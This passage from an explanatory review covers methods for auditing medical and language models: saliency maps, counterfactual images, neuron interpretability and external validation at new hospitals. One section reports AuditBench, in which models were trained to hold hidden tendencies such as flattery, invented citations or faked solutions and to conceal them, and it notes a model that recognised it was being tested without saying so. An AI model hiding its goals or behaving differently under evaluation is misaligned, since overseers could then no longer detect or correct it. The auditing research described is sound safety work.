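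The gradient can miss a pixel that matters. Suppose the output rises with a pixel's brightness x until x reaches 1 and then stays level, so that f = min(x, 1). At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although setting the pixel to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. A method called integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies by the total change in the pixel. Here the gradient is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the rest, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which correctly matches the drop in output.

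Some saliency maps look convincing but have little to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed replacing a trained network's weights with random ones and redrawing the map. They did this for the whole network, for one layer at a time, and cumulatively from the output layer back towards the input. Whatever the network has learned is in its weights, so a map that barely changes can't be showing what it learned. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of one trained on the correct labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, two popular methods, among those whose maps did not depend on the model's parameters or training data.

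One cause of such failures is that the map partly copies the image. Some methods multiply each pixel's gradient by its brightness, so a black pixel scores zero whatever the weights are, and a white digit on a black background keeps its outline. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), the outline of a 3 was still visible in the map of a network trained on random labels. Another method still showed the shape of a bird after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers. Making the possible classes compete for each pixel removed much of this structure.

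Other methods do better on this test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that left the gradient calculation unmodified responded to random weights. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell close to zero once the last layer was random. The choice of measure matters, though, since two maps can share an obvious outline and still rank the individual pixels quite differently. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) tested an image model that produces its maps as part of its own calculation, and these also changed greatly when the weights did. Passing the test doesn't show that a map is informative, since a map that turned the weights into meaningless speckle would pass too.

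Medical researchers have also compared saliency maps with the places where radiologists see disease. Arun and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tried eight methods on chest X-rays with pneumonia or a collapsed lung. Every method failed at least one of their criteria, and networks trained to locate the disease did so more accurately. Saporta and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, found that all seven methods they tested located abnormalities less well than a radiologist. The map may misrepresent the model in these cases, or it may correctly show that the model relies on something outside the diseased area.

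Saliency maps sometimes reveal the second case, which an auditor would want to know about. Grote cites a study in which many networks that detected Covid-19 on chest X-rays relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. But each map explains only one image, and it shows a clinician "where to look but not what to see". If it highlights a mole, the cue could be the mole's colour, its border or a hair lying across it. A change in lighting affects every pixel, so no region of the map would stand out.

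### Altered images of skin lesions

Generating a counterfactual image gets around this problem. The auditor trains a second network to alter a photograph slightly, so that it still looks realistic but the classifier's answer changes, then looks at what changed. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) used this method to audit five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions resembling it. Two were smartphone apps available to consumers. Several other developers declined to share their models' weights, so the researchers could not audit those models.

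DeGrave and colleagues used 20,260 images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of skin, and 889 ordinary clinical photographs. They trained a separate generator for each classifier and each kind of image, ten in all. Each generator turned an image into two versions, one that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant. Comparing the two versions with each other, rather than with the original, guards against mistaking distortions the generator typically introduces for cues the classifier uses. They also changed an earlier training method so that it penalised alterations that did not move the classifier's output in the desired direction.

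Two dermatologists independently examined thousands of pairs in random order, without being told which version was which. They recorded any difference they could describe, without a fixed list. The most frequent difference, noted in most pairs, was darker pigmentation of the lesion, which dermatologists also associate with melanoma. One classifier, ModelDerm, treated darker lesions as *less* suspicious in dermatoscope images, a type of image it had not been trained on.

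The classifiers also responded to the surrounding skin. Hair around the lesion usually shifted predictions for dermatoscope images towards benign, and skin grooves did the same for two classifiers. A darker background consistently shifted predictions for clinical photographs towards malignant, most of all for a classifier trained only on light skin. The generators could not separate skin tone from lighting, so this may be a direct effect of skin colour, an effect of the camera, or both. An overall pink tint shifted predictions in different directions depending on the classifier.

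The tint was easy to test separately, because a program can change an image's colour without changing anything else. DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermatoscope images. The classifier DeepDerm gave pinker images lower melanoma scores, by as much as 0.17, and the app Scanoma gave them higher ones, as the generators' altered images had suggested. This is good evidence that both classifiers respond to a feature of the photograph with no clear medical meaning. The researchers could not add or remove hair or a pattern of pigment as cleanly, so the evidence for those cues depends more on the generators.

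How often a cue appears in the pairs is also a poor measure of its importance. A generator may produce some changes more easily than others, and a dermatologist may overlook a subtle change that has a large effect. Even realistic images could leave out a cue that the classifier uses. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, eye specialists could hardly tell generated retinal images from real ones, but this result only shows how realistic the images were.

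Auditors can estimate what such an audit has missed by calculating how much of a model's performance the identified cues explain. An abstract on Stanford's *All Publications* page describes DREAM, a method for finding the cues that let models infer demographic attributes from medical images. The cues it found explained about 42% of performance in dermatology and about 15% in radiology. Most audits report no comparable figure, so readers cannot tell whether an audit has found most of the cues or only a few.

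### Probes, neurons and learned features

An auditor can examine the network's activations instead of altering its input. A probe trained on an X-ray classifier's activations might reveal which hospital took each picture, but the classifier may not use that information, just as most of the chess networks seemed to make little use of the decoded board. Editing the activations, as Li's team did with OthelloGPT, would help show whether it does. A probe also needs labels, so it can detect only things that someone has already thought of.

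An auditor can study neurons without such a list. In the relevant layers of a language model, each neuron calculates one number, its activation, multiplies a fixed vector by this number, and adds the result to the data that later layers use. The auditor can therefore check which inputs activate a neuron and what it adds when active, and can switch it off to see what changes.

For several years, most researchers doubted that this approach would get far. Anthropic (2023) described many neurons as "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to mixtures of unrelated things, such as a neuron in an image network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) used probes restricted to a few neurons and found clear examples of neurons with a single meaning as well as mixed ones. The usual explanation for the mixed neurons was superposition, the idea that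 a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons.

Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders to pull the concepts apart. A sparse autoencoder approximates the activation vector x as a sum of learned directions dᵢ, called features, with strengths aᵢ that are mostly zero:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_F d_F

Here b is a constant vector and F, the number of features, is usually much larger than the number of entries in x. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability journal, training penalises both the error of the approximation and the total strength of the features so that a small set of active features accounts for any given input. The auditor then studies an approximation of the network and doesn't examine whatever the approximation leaves out. Auditors also often can't tell from common summary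 scores whether the features reflect what a network has learned, because autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can score well too. Saliency maps have a similar problem.

In late 2026 several groups argued that the neurons had been readable all along. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata estimated from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023 a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of a model's neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models, but presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

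A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested whether descriptions of neurons are accurate enough to make predictions. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron studied in another Qwen model. Given only the description, a separate model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, since even the description "American geography" would do well for a neuron that responds to Colorado. A harder test replaced the neuron's activations with ones simulated from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off.

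Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both to text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and to text about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. Its contribution is the same in both cases, although it seems to mix software and scripture when judged by what activates it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Earlier, Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), found that an explanation built from neurons needs no more parts than one built from sparse-autoencoder features. This removes one reason to train a second model, the sparse autoencoder, before an audit.

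Even if every neuron has a clear description, an auditor may have too many to read. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the layers they studied, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in error in 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or piece of a word) fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The inneratom-ai group has not yet tested Cammarata's 90% estimate.

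These findings are about language models and networks for everyday photographs, where neurons often respond to things with ordinary names, such as Colorado or a kind of car. But a neuron in an X-ray network may respond to a faint texture that radiologists have no word for, and somebody would have to work out whether the texture comes from disease or from the scanner.

Some leading teams also no longer have a complete account of a large network as their main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a turn away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey reported a similar shift at Anthropic, towards monitoring models and investigating particular cases of unwanted behaviour.

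### How often do audit tools find a planted behaviour?

An audit of a dermatology classifier can't measure what share of the classifier's cues it found, because nobody knows the full list. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden tendencies, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each tendency into a model using either example conversations or invented documents describing the behaviour, then used one of two methods to train the model not to disclose it. Covering every combination took 56 models.

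The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target and use one extra tool, and it made ten guesses at the end. An audit succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses the model's activations? | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
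| Many automatically written texts for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Many attempts at having the model write the user's side of a chat | No | 53.2% |
| Many replies with their opening words supplied | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated tester | No | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

Tools that use activations helped on some models and hurt on others. On the easiest kind of model to audit, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three to four points. The hardest models to audit had that stronger training and had learned from example conversations. On these, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

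In one set of audits, the auditor, Haiku 4.5, examined a model that argued against AI regulation. Ordinary chat exposed this behaviour in one of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to regulation and criticism of government, exposed it in eight, and supplying the opening words of many replies exposed it in 15. Another model faked solutions to impossible programming problems. The autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the auditor still asked generic questions about coding and missed the behaviour. Some of the failures therefore occurred because the auditor did not form the right hypothesis from relevant evidence. A more capable auditor might do better with the same tools.

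Sheshadri and colleagues caution that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own. The target models could also have other unwanted behaviours inherited from the original Llama model, and finding them would not count towards the score.

Tools for reading activations have improved since. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Auditors given these descriptions did better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than auditors given the alternatives. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions also indicated that the model sometimes detected that it was being tested but did not mention this in its answers.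 Training rewards accurate reconstructions but does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked their main findings by independent methods. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), also by Shone and Dunlap, reports that comparing each neuron before and after fine-tuning helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. That comparison requires the model from before fine-tuning, which buyers of commercial medical products would seldom have.

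### The asthma rule

All these methods are ways to explain a model that was not built to be readable. The best-known argument for building readable models instead comes from research on pneumonia in the 1990s. Researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was among the most accurate. Another program, which learned if-then rules from the same records, produced the rule that asthma *lowers* the risk of death.

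Doctors could explain this pattern. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where prompt treatment made them less likely to die than other patients. Quinn and colleagues attributed the error to a missing variable, the intensity of treatment. Held-out records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern, because it was real. But a doctor who used it to send asthmatics home would have removed the care that produced it. The team decided against using the neural network. It had presumably learned the same pattern, and correcting that one would not have shown whether it had learned others like it.

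Caruana and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the problem with an additive model, which calculates a patient's log-odds of death as a sum of separate terms:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + a few terms for pairs of variables

Training determines the shape of each term in the additive model, so the risk can rise slowly with age, then jump, then level off. A doctor can look at every term as a graph. If the term for asthma is −0.5, a patient whose risk would otherwise be 10% gets a prediction of 6.3%. The asthma effect appeared in this model too, and an expert who objects to such a term can set it to zero without changing the others. On held-out patients, the model had an AUROC of 0.858, slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest, which nobody can read in the same way.

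If developers delete the asthma column and retrain the model, correlated columns, such as a record of wheezing, can take over part of its effect. Developers can partly avoid this by keeping the column during training and removing its term afterwards. In either case, a doctor has to notice that the term is wrong. This one was easy to notice because every doctor knows that asthma does not protect people from pneumonia.

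### Does a readable model have to be less accurate?

Rudin, whose criticism of COMPAS included three readable rules that matched its accuracy, objects to explaining opaque models at all when the stakes are high. If an explanation agreed with the model in every case, people could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation that sometimes disagrees with the model is wrong for some patients, and nobody knows which. This is a strong objection to using simplified stand-in models to explain a patient's score. It is weaker against the audit by DeGrave and colleagues, who established that a pink tint changes two classifiers' scores but did not claim to describe everything those classifiers do.

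Rudin also argues that a readable model with the same accuracy will often exist. When a great many models score almost equally well on the same data, as D'Amour and colleagues found they often do, at least one is likely to be simple enough to read. The pneumonia result fits this argument, and so do many other datasets with meaningful columns. It is much less clear that any accurate model for raw images is readable, since researchers spent decades building features by hand without finding one.

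Grote distinguishes strong interpretability, as in a regression or a small decision tree, from moderate interpretability, as in models that combine a deep network with readable parts. BagNets, an example of the moderate kind, score each small patch of an image separately and add up the results, so a map of the patch scores accounts for the whole output. Grote reports that they performed nearly as well as leading networks on a standard set of photographs. But the map doesn't explain why a patch got its score, because a deep network calculated it.

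Another example is a mammography model that compares the edge of a lump with prototypes from earlier cases. It uses radiologists' markings to discourage reliance on irrelevant parts of the image. Radiologists had an AUROC of 0.91, and the model scored about seven points lower. Grote points out that it remains unclear how the model compares with an unconstrained network on the same images, which is the comparison needed to determine how much accuracy is lost by making the model readable. Concept bottleneck models, which predict named findings before a diagnosis, are a further compromise.

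Small differences in benchmark accuracy are also weak evidence that a readable model would perform worse in practice. Grote cites a review of medical imaging in which the top tenth of models on one benchmark gave noisy results on another. A readable model that scores a point lower at the hospital where it was developed might do just as well elsewhere. But this is an empirical claim about particular tasks, and Grote concedes that a new network could refute it for any of them. Where a deep network is clearly more accurate, as on many kinds of medical image, using a regression instead would mean more missed diagnoses, which would have to be weighed against the benefit of making errors easier to find.

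### Explanations in the hands of clinicians

An explanation might also protect patients by helping a doctor recognise when a model is wrong. Grote reports that medical students who saw saliency maps learned to attend to cues they would otherwise have missed, but the study did not establish that they made fewer diagnostic errors. In another experiment Grote cites, people had trouble spotting faults even in quite simple, readable models because they had too much information to take in.

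*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) reports a randomised test with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. The clinicians reviewed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some cases came with predictions from an ordinary model and others from a deliberately biased one, which, for example, diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the regions that had influenced the model.

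Without any model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 with them. Heatmaps appeared to reduce the biased model's harm by 2.3 points, but this difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The results are consistent with a modest benefit from heatmaps, but not with one large enough to cancel the harm.

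The clinicians were making hypothetical decisions in an online survey, and might take more care with a real patient, or have less time. Their task was also harder in one way than an auditor's, because each clinician saw only a few heatmaps, one at a time, and a bias towards diagnosing pneumonia in older patients shows up when someone compares many patients of different ages. The dermatologists who found the pink tint had thousands of pairs to compare.

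## What have tests of clinical models at new hospitals found?

A hospital can look for hidden faults in a finished model by running it on data from its own past patients, without inspecting the model or relying on clinicians to notice the faults. This test is called external validation if the hospital did not supply any of the training data. If the model depends on a cue that works only where it was trained, it should lose accuracy elsewhere.

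### Pneumonia, hip fractures and Covid-19

When Zech, Badgeley and colleagues wrote *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), they knew of no earlier test of this kind for networks that read X-rays. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They trained the same kind of network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images, and on both. The table gives each network's AUROC for pneumonia on images not used to train it.

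| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at one hospital did clearly worse at the other. Their performance dropped less in Indiana, and those drops were not statistically significant. But the Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the test could have missed a real drop.

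The network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on the mixed test set but only 0.733 and 0.805 when tested on each hospital's images separately. The labels marked pneumonia on 34% of Mount Sinai images and about 1% of NIH images. If we randomly draw one patient with pneumonia and one without from the mixed set, the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH roughly 73% of the time. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient orders these pairs correctly. In about 25% of pairs, both patients come from the same hospital, and the rule is right half the time. The rule therefore scores about 0.86 without using anything in the lungs, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861. The network trained on both sources was still the best of the three in Indiana, but its 0.931 greatly overstated how well it recognised pneumonia.

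A controlled experiment showed that networks exploit this difference. The researchers assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and 5% of each group had pneumonia. When the disease was equally common at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, the network scored 0.899 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana.

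Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital where an image was taken, and it was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. A further network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department in all 6,254 test images. Only by looking through the images did the researchers find the likely reason, which was that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and the emergency department's files had black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%), so even a network trained and used at a single hospital could use the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

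Several of the same researchers then studied hip fractures within the Mount Sinai system in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019). They collected 23,602 X-rays, 3% of which showed a fracture, along with 19 facts about each patient and visit. Their models predicted all 19 from the image better than chance, and identified the scanner model perfectly. The image model detected fractures with an AUROC of 0.78. A model that used only facts about how the hospital handled the case, such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, reached 0.89.

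To see what the image model was using, the researchers paired each X-ray showing a fracture with one from a similar patient without a fracture. When they matched patients on age and sex alone, the AUROC was 0.76, so that check would have found nothing wrong. The AUROC was 0.67 when they also matched on weight relative to height, pain and recent falls, and it fell to 0.52, indistinguishable from chance, when they added the hospital variables.

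This model was unusually weak. The researchers shrank each X-ray to 299 × 299 pixels, processed it with a network trained on everyday photographs, and reduced the result to ten numbers before fitting a simple classifier. This processing might have removed fine fracture lines. They also reanalysed a stronger Australian model, whose developers had cropped the images to the hip joint and kept more detail. Its AUROC was 0.99 both before and after matching, although the researchers had fewer variables to match on. Hip-fracture models therefore do not have to depend on such cues.

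During the Covid-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected the disease accurately on chest X-rays. The teams had taken their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks the same way, with 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and negative images from the NIH. The networks lost about half of their predictive performance when tested on images from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the original collection, and simpler models had the same problem. The drop in performance remained when the team counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of Covid-19.

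Saliency maps often highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, as well as arrows and the edges of the image. The researchers also trained generators to make Covid-negative images look positive and positive images look negative. The generators changed the lungs in medically plausible ways, but they often changed the side markers too. Swapping the markers between positive and negative images altered the networks' outputs more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the shoulders to the top edge of an image raised the predicted odds of Covid-19.

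All three teams were testing a suspicion they already had. Zech and colleagues had to think of testing whether a network could identify the hospital, and Badgeley and colleagues could match patients only on variables that the hospital had recorded. Generators come closer to a search that needs no prior suspicion, but DeGrave and colleagues used them because they already suspected a problem with how others had assembled their data. Someone also had to recognise that a marker or the position of a shoulder was irrelevant to the disease.

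### The average loss in intensive care, and what AUROC leaves out

The researchers in these studies had reason to doubt the models they tested, so the results don't show how much performance a typical model loses. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies of models that predict deterioration in intensive care from structured records. Only 84 of them included external validation. The AUROC fell by 0.037 on average, less than the reviewers had expected from earlier work. Individual results ranged from a gain of 0.14 to a loss of 0.39, and about half the models lost more than 0.05.

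A model can become useless even if its AUROC falls only slightly, because hospitals act when a score crosses a threshold, and AUROC does not take that threshold into account. If a different scanner halved every score, the AUROC would stay the same, but a patient whose score dropped from 0.8 to 0.4 would no longer trigger an alarm set at 0.5. Rockenschaub and colleagues cite a 2019 competition on predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The competing models' AUROC fell only mildly at a new hospital, but on a measure that rewarded timely warnings, they did worse there than making no predictions.

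Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) report an extreme case in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*. They trained two networks on NIH chest X-rays and tested them on images from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. At Stanford, one network's average AUROC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824, and its AUROC for oedema (fluid in the lungs) was still 0.83. But at the threshold chosen on NIH data, it detected only one of 121 oedema cases, compared with 42% of cases at the NIH. The other network detected none. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a similar failure, in which a network trained on one US collection and tested on another had a sensitivity of 0.1% and a specificity of 99.9%. A hospital can often fix this by choosing a new threshold on a sample of its own labelled images, but the AUROC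 alone would not show that one is needed.

In Hanoi, the same network's average AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.893. The Hanoi labels were a consensus of five radiologists, while a program had extracted the NIH labels from written reports and made mistakes. A model can look better at a new hospital because the labels there are more reliable.

Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether saliency maps could warn staff about individual errors. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and added this measure to an error detector based on the model's confidence. It never raised the detector's AUROC by more than 0.011. For one network, it made the detector worse in Hanoi, because more concentrated maps tended to accompany correct findings there, while the detector had learned a weak opposite pattern at the NIH. Confidence alone was modestly useful. In Hanoi, 57% of the findings reported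 by the same network were wrong, and keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42%.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that scores hospital patients for the risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Version 1, released in 2018, is a penalised logistic regression, a weighted sum with a penalty that keeps the weights small. Version 2, from 2022, adds up the results of many small decision trees. Neither version is end-to-end, because both start from named variables in the patient's record.

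Both versions are proprietary, but critics could still name a likely fault in version 1, which used antibiotic orders as predictors. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert that depends on the order may come too late to help. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, list this among the probable reasons for version 1's poor results at new hospitals. They also report that Epic addressed earlier criticisms in version 2. An X-ray network's inputs are all pixels, so nobody could find an equivalent fault by reading a list of them.

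Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. At each system, they set the threshold to detect 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
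| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its positive predictive value from 0.07 to 0.14. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have detected fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its alarms were correct than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

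The sites differed this much even though each had first tuned the model on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is easier to predict when patients arrive with it than when they develop it in hospital, and that specialist centres have more complicated patients. The researchers also had to exclude patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, which removed 30% of cases in Michigan and 10% at Emory. Four sites that differ in all these ways are too few to show how much each factor contributed.

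The results also depend on what counts as one prediction. The table counts each hospital visit as one case. When Wong and colleagues evaluated each score separately, sepsis followed within four hours for only 2% to 4% of scores above the threshold. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches at three hospitals around Boston, using version 2 without local tuning. The AUROC was 0.86 per patient but 0.62 per prediction, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

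The per-patient method favours the model. For a patient who develops sepsis, it takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores any earlier false alarms. For everyone else, it takes the highest score of the whole stay, but most of those stays were short, so there was less time for a false alarm. The per-prediction method also requires arbitrary choices, such as how many hours ahead to look.

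Tuttle and colleagues had the advantage of testing a model that ran silently, without showing its scores to staff. The usual definition of sepsis requires doctors to have ordered antibiotics and taken a culture, so a visible alert could prompt those orders and help create the diagnosis it predicted. Wong and colleagues studied visible alerts but found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates after version 2 replaced version 1, so this effect was probably small.

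### Foundation models for medical images

Many developers of imaging tools now start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on a huge collection of images, and either fine-tune it or train a small classifier on the vectors it produces. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten such models for tissue slides. For each image they found the 50 others with the most similar vectors, and calculated

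R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same medical centre)

with both counts added up over all images. If R is below 1, images resemble each other more by where they came from than by the disease they show. Nine of the ten models scored below 1, and the best, Virchow2, scored 1.2. From the vectors of one model, Phikon-v2, a simple classifier could name the medical centre with 99% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%.

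To see whether this information affects diagnoses, the researchers analysed the mistakes of a classifier that gives each image the most common cancer type among its neighbours. If the centre made no difference, one in five of the neighbours that caused these mistakes would have come from the image's own centre. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest of these neighbours did. A classifier trained to ignore the centre might do better than this simple one. But *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a later comparison of 20 models in which correcting both the staining of the slides and the vectors did not eliminate the loss of performance at other centres. Models trained on more data tended to be more robust.

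Results for chest X-rays are more encouraging. In *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, the AUROC of five pretrained networks fell by only 0.009 to 0.027 on two outside collections. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) reports on a Thai system trained on 874,858 images from one hospital. The system's mean AUROC was 0.994 on held-out images and 0.970 at 13 hospitals across Thailand. This means that, given one image with a finding and one without, it ranked them wrongly five times as often at the 13 hospitals (3% of pairs, up from 0.6%). An AUROC of 0.970 is still very good, so a model trained at one hospital does not always fail elsewhere.

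Outside partners also tested *nnFoundation* (2026), a family of models for three-dimensional scans, on data that the developers never saw. Each partner trained the pretrained network further on its own data, which consistently gave better results than starting from random weights, by amounts that varied between sites. These results support using nnFoundation as a starting point, but they don't show whether a finished model from one hospital works at another.

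Models with readable parts can suffer such losses too. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* tested the mammography model that compares a lump's edge with prototypes, along with other models. All of them did worse on data from another university and a commercial supplier, where AUROC fell by an average of 0.12.

### Taking the image away

Multimodal models accept both text and images, and developers often test them on exam-style questions about a medical picture. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the pictures from such questions in *The Illusion of Readiness*. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from the medical journal *JAMA*. Some of the model's success without pictures is legitimate, because the written case often contains enough clues for a diagnosis.

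The researchers therefore picked 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture. GPT-5 answered 66.3% correctly with the pictures and 37.7% without them. Guessing among the five options would give 20%. Its accuracy without pictures fell to 20% after the researchers replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. The model may have memorised some questions, or learned which option tends to be correct in a familiar set. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the pictures because it usually refused to answer, which would be the safer response in a clinic.

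*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six sets of questions when the images were missing. The models often described the missing image in confident detail. The researchers also trained a small text-only language model on the public questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out questions, it beat every multimodal model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It could only have used patterns in the wording, so a high score on that benchmark is poor evidence that a model can read X-rays.

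Removing an image shows how a model answers without it, but not whether the model uses an image when it has one. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues tested this in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) by keeping each yes-or-no question the same and swapping in another patient's X-ray. A model that answered correctly for the first patient should change its answer if the new patient differs on the finding in question, and keep it otherwise.

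LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered yes to every question whatever the image. Mistral-Small-4 changed about 15% of its correct answers when the finding differed and 14% when it did not, so its changes were almost unrelated to the finding. Three other multimodal models used the image, but they changed only about half of their correct answers when the finding differed. On the full question set, a language model that was given only the text scored 55.3%, more than LLaVA-Med-7B or Mistral-Small-4. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

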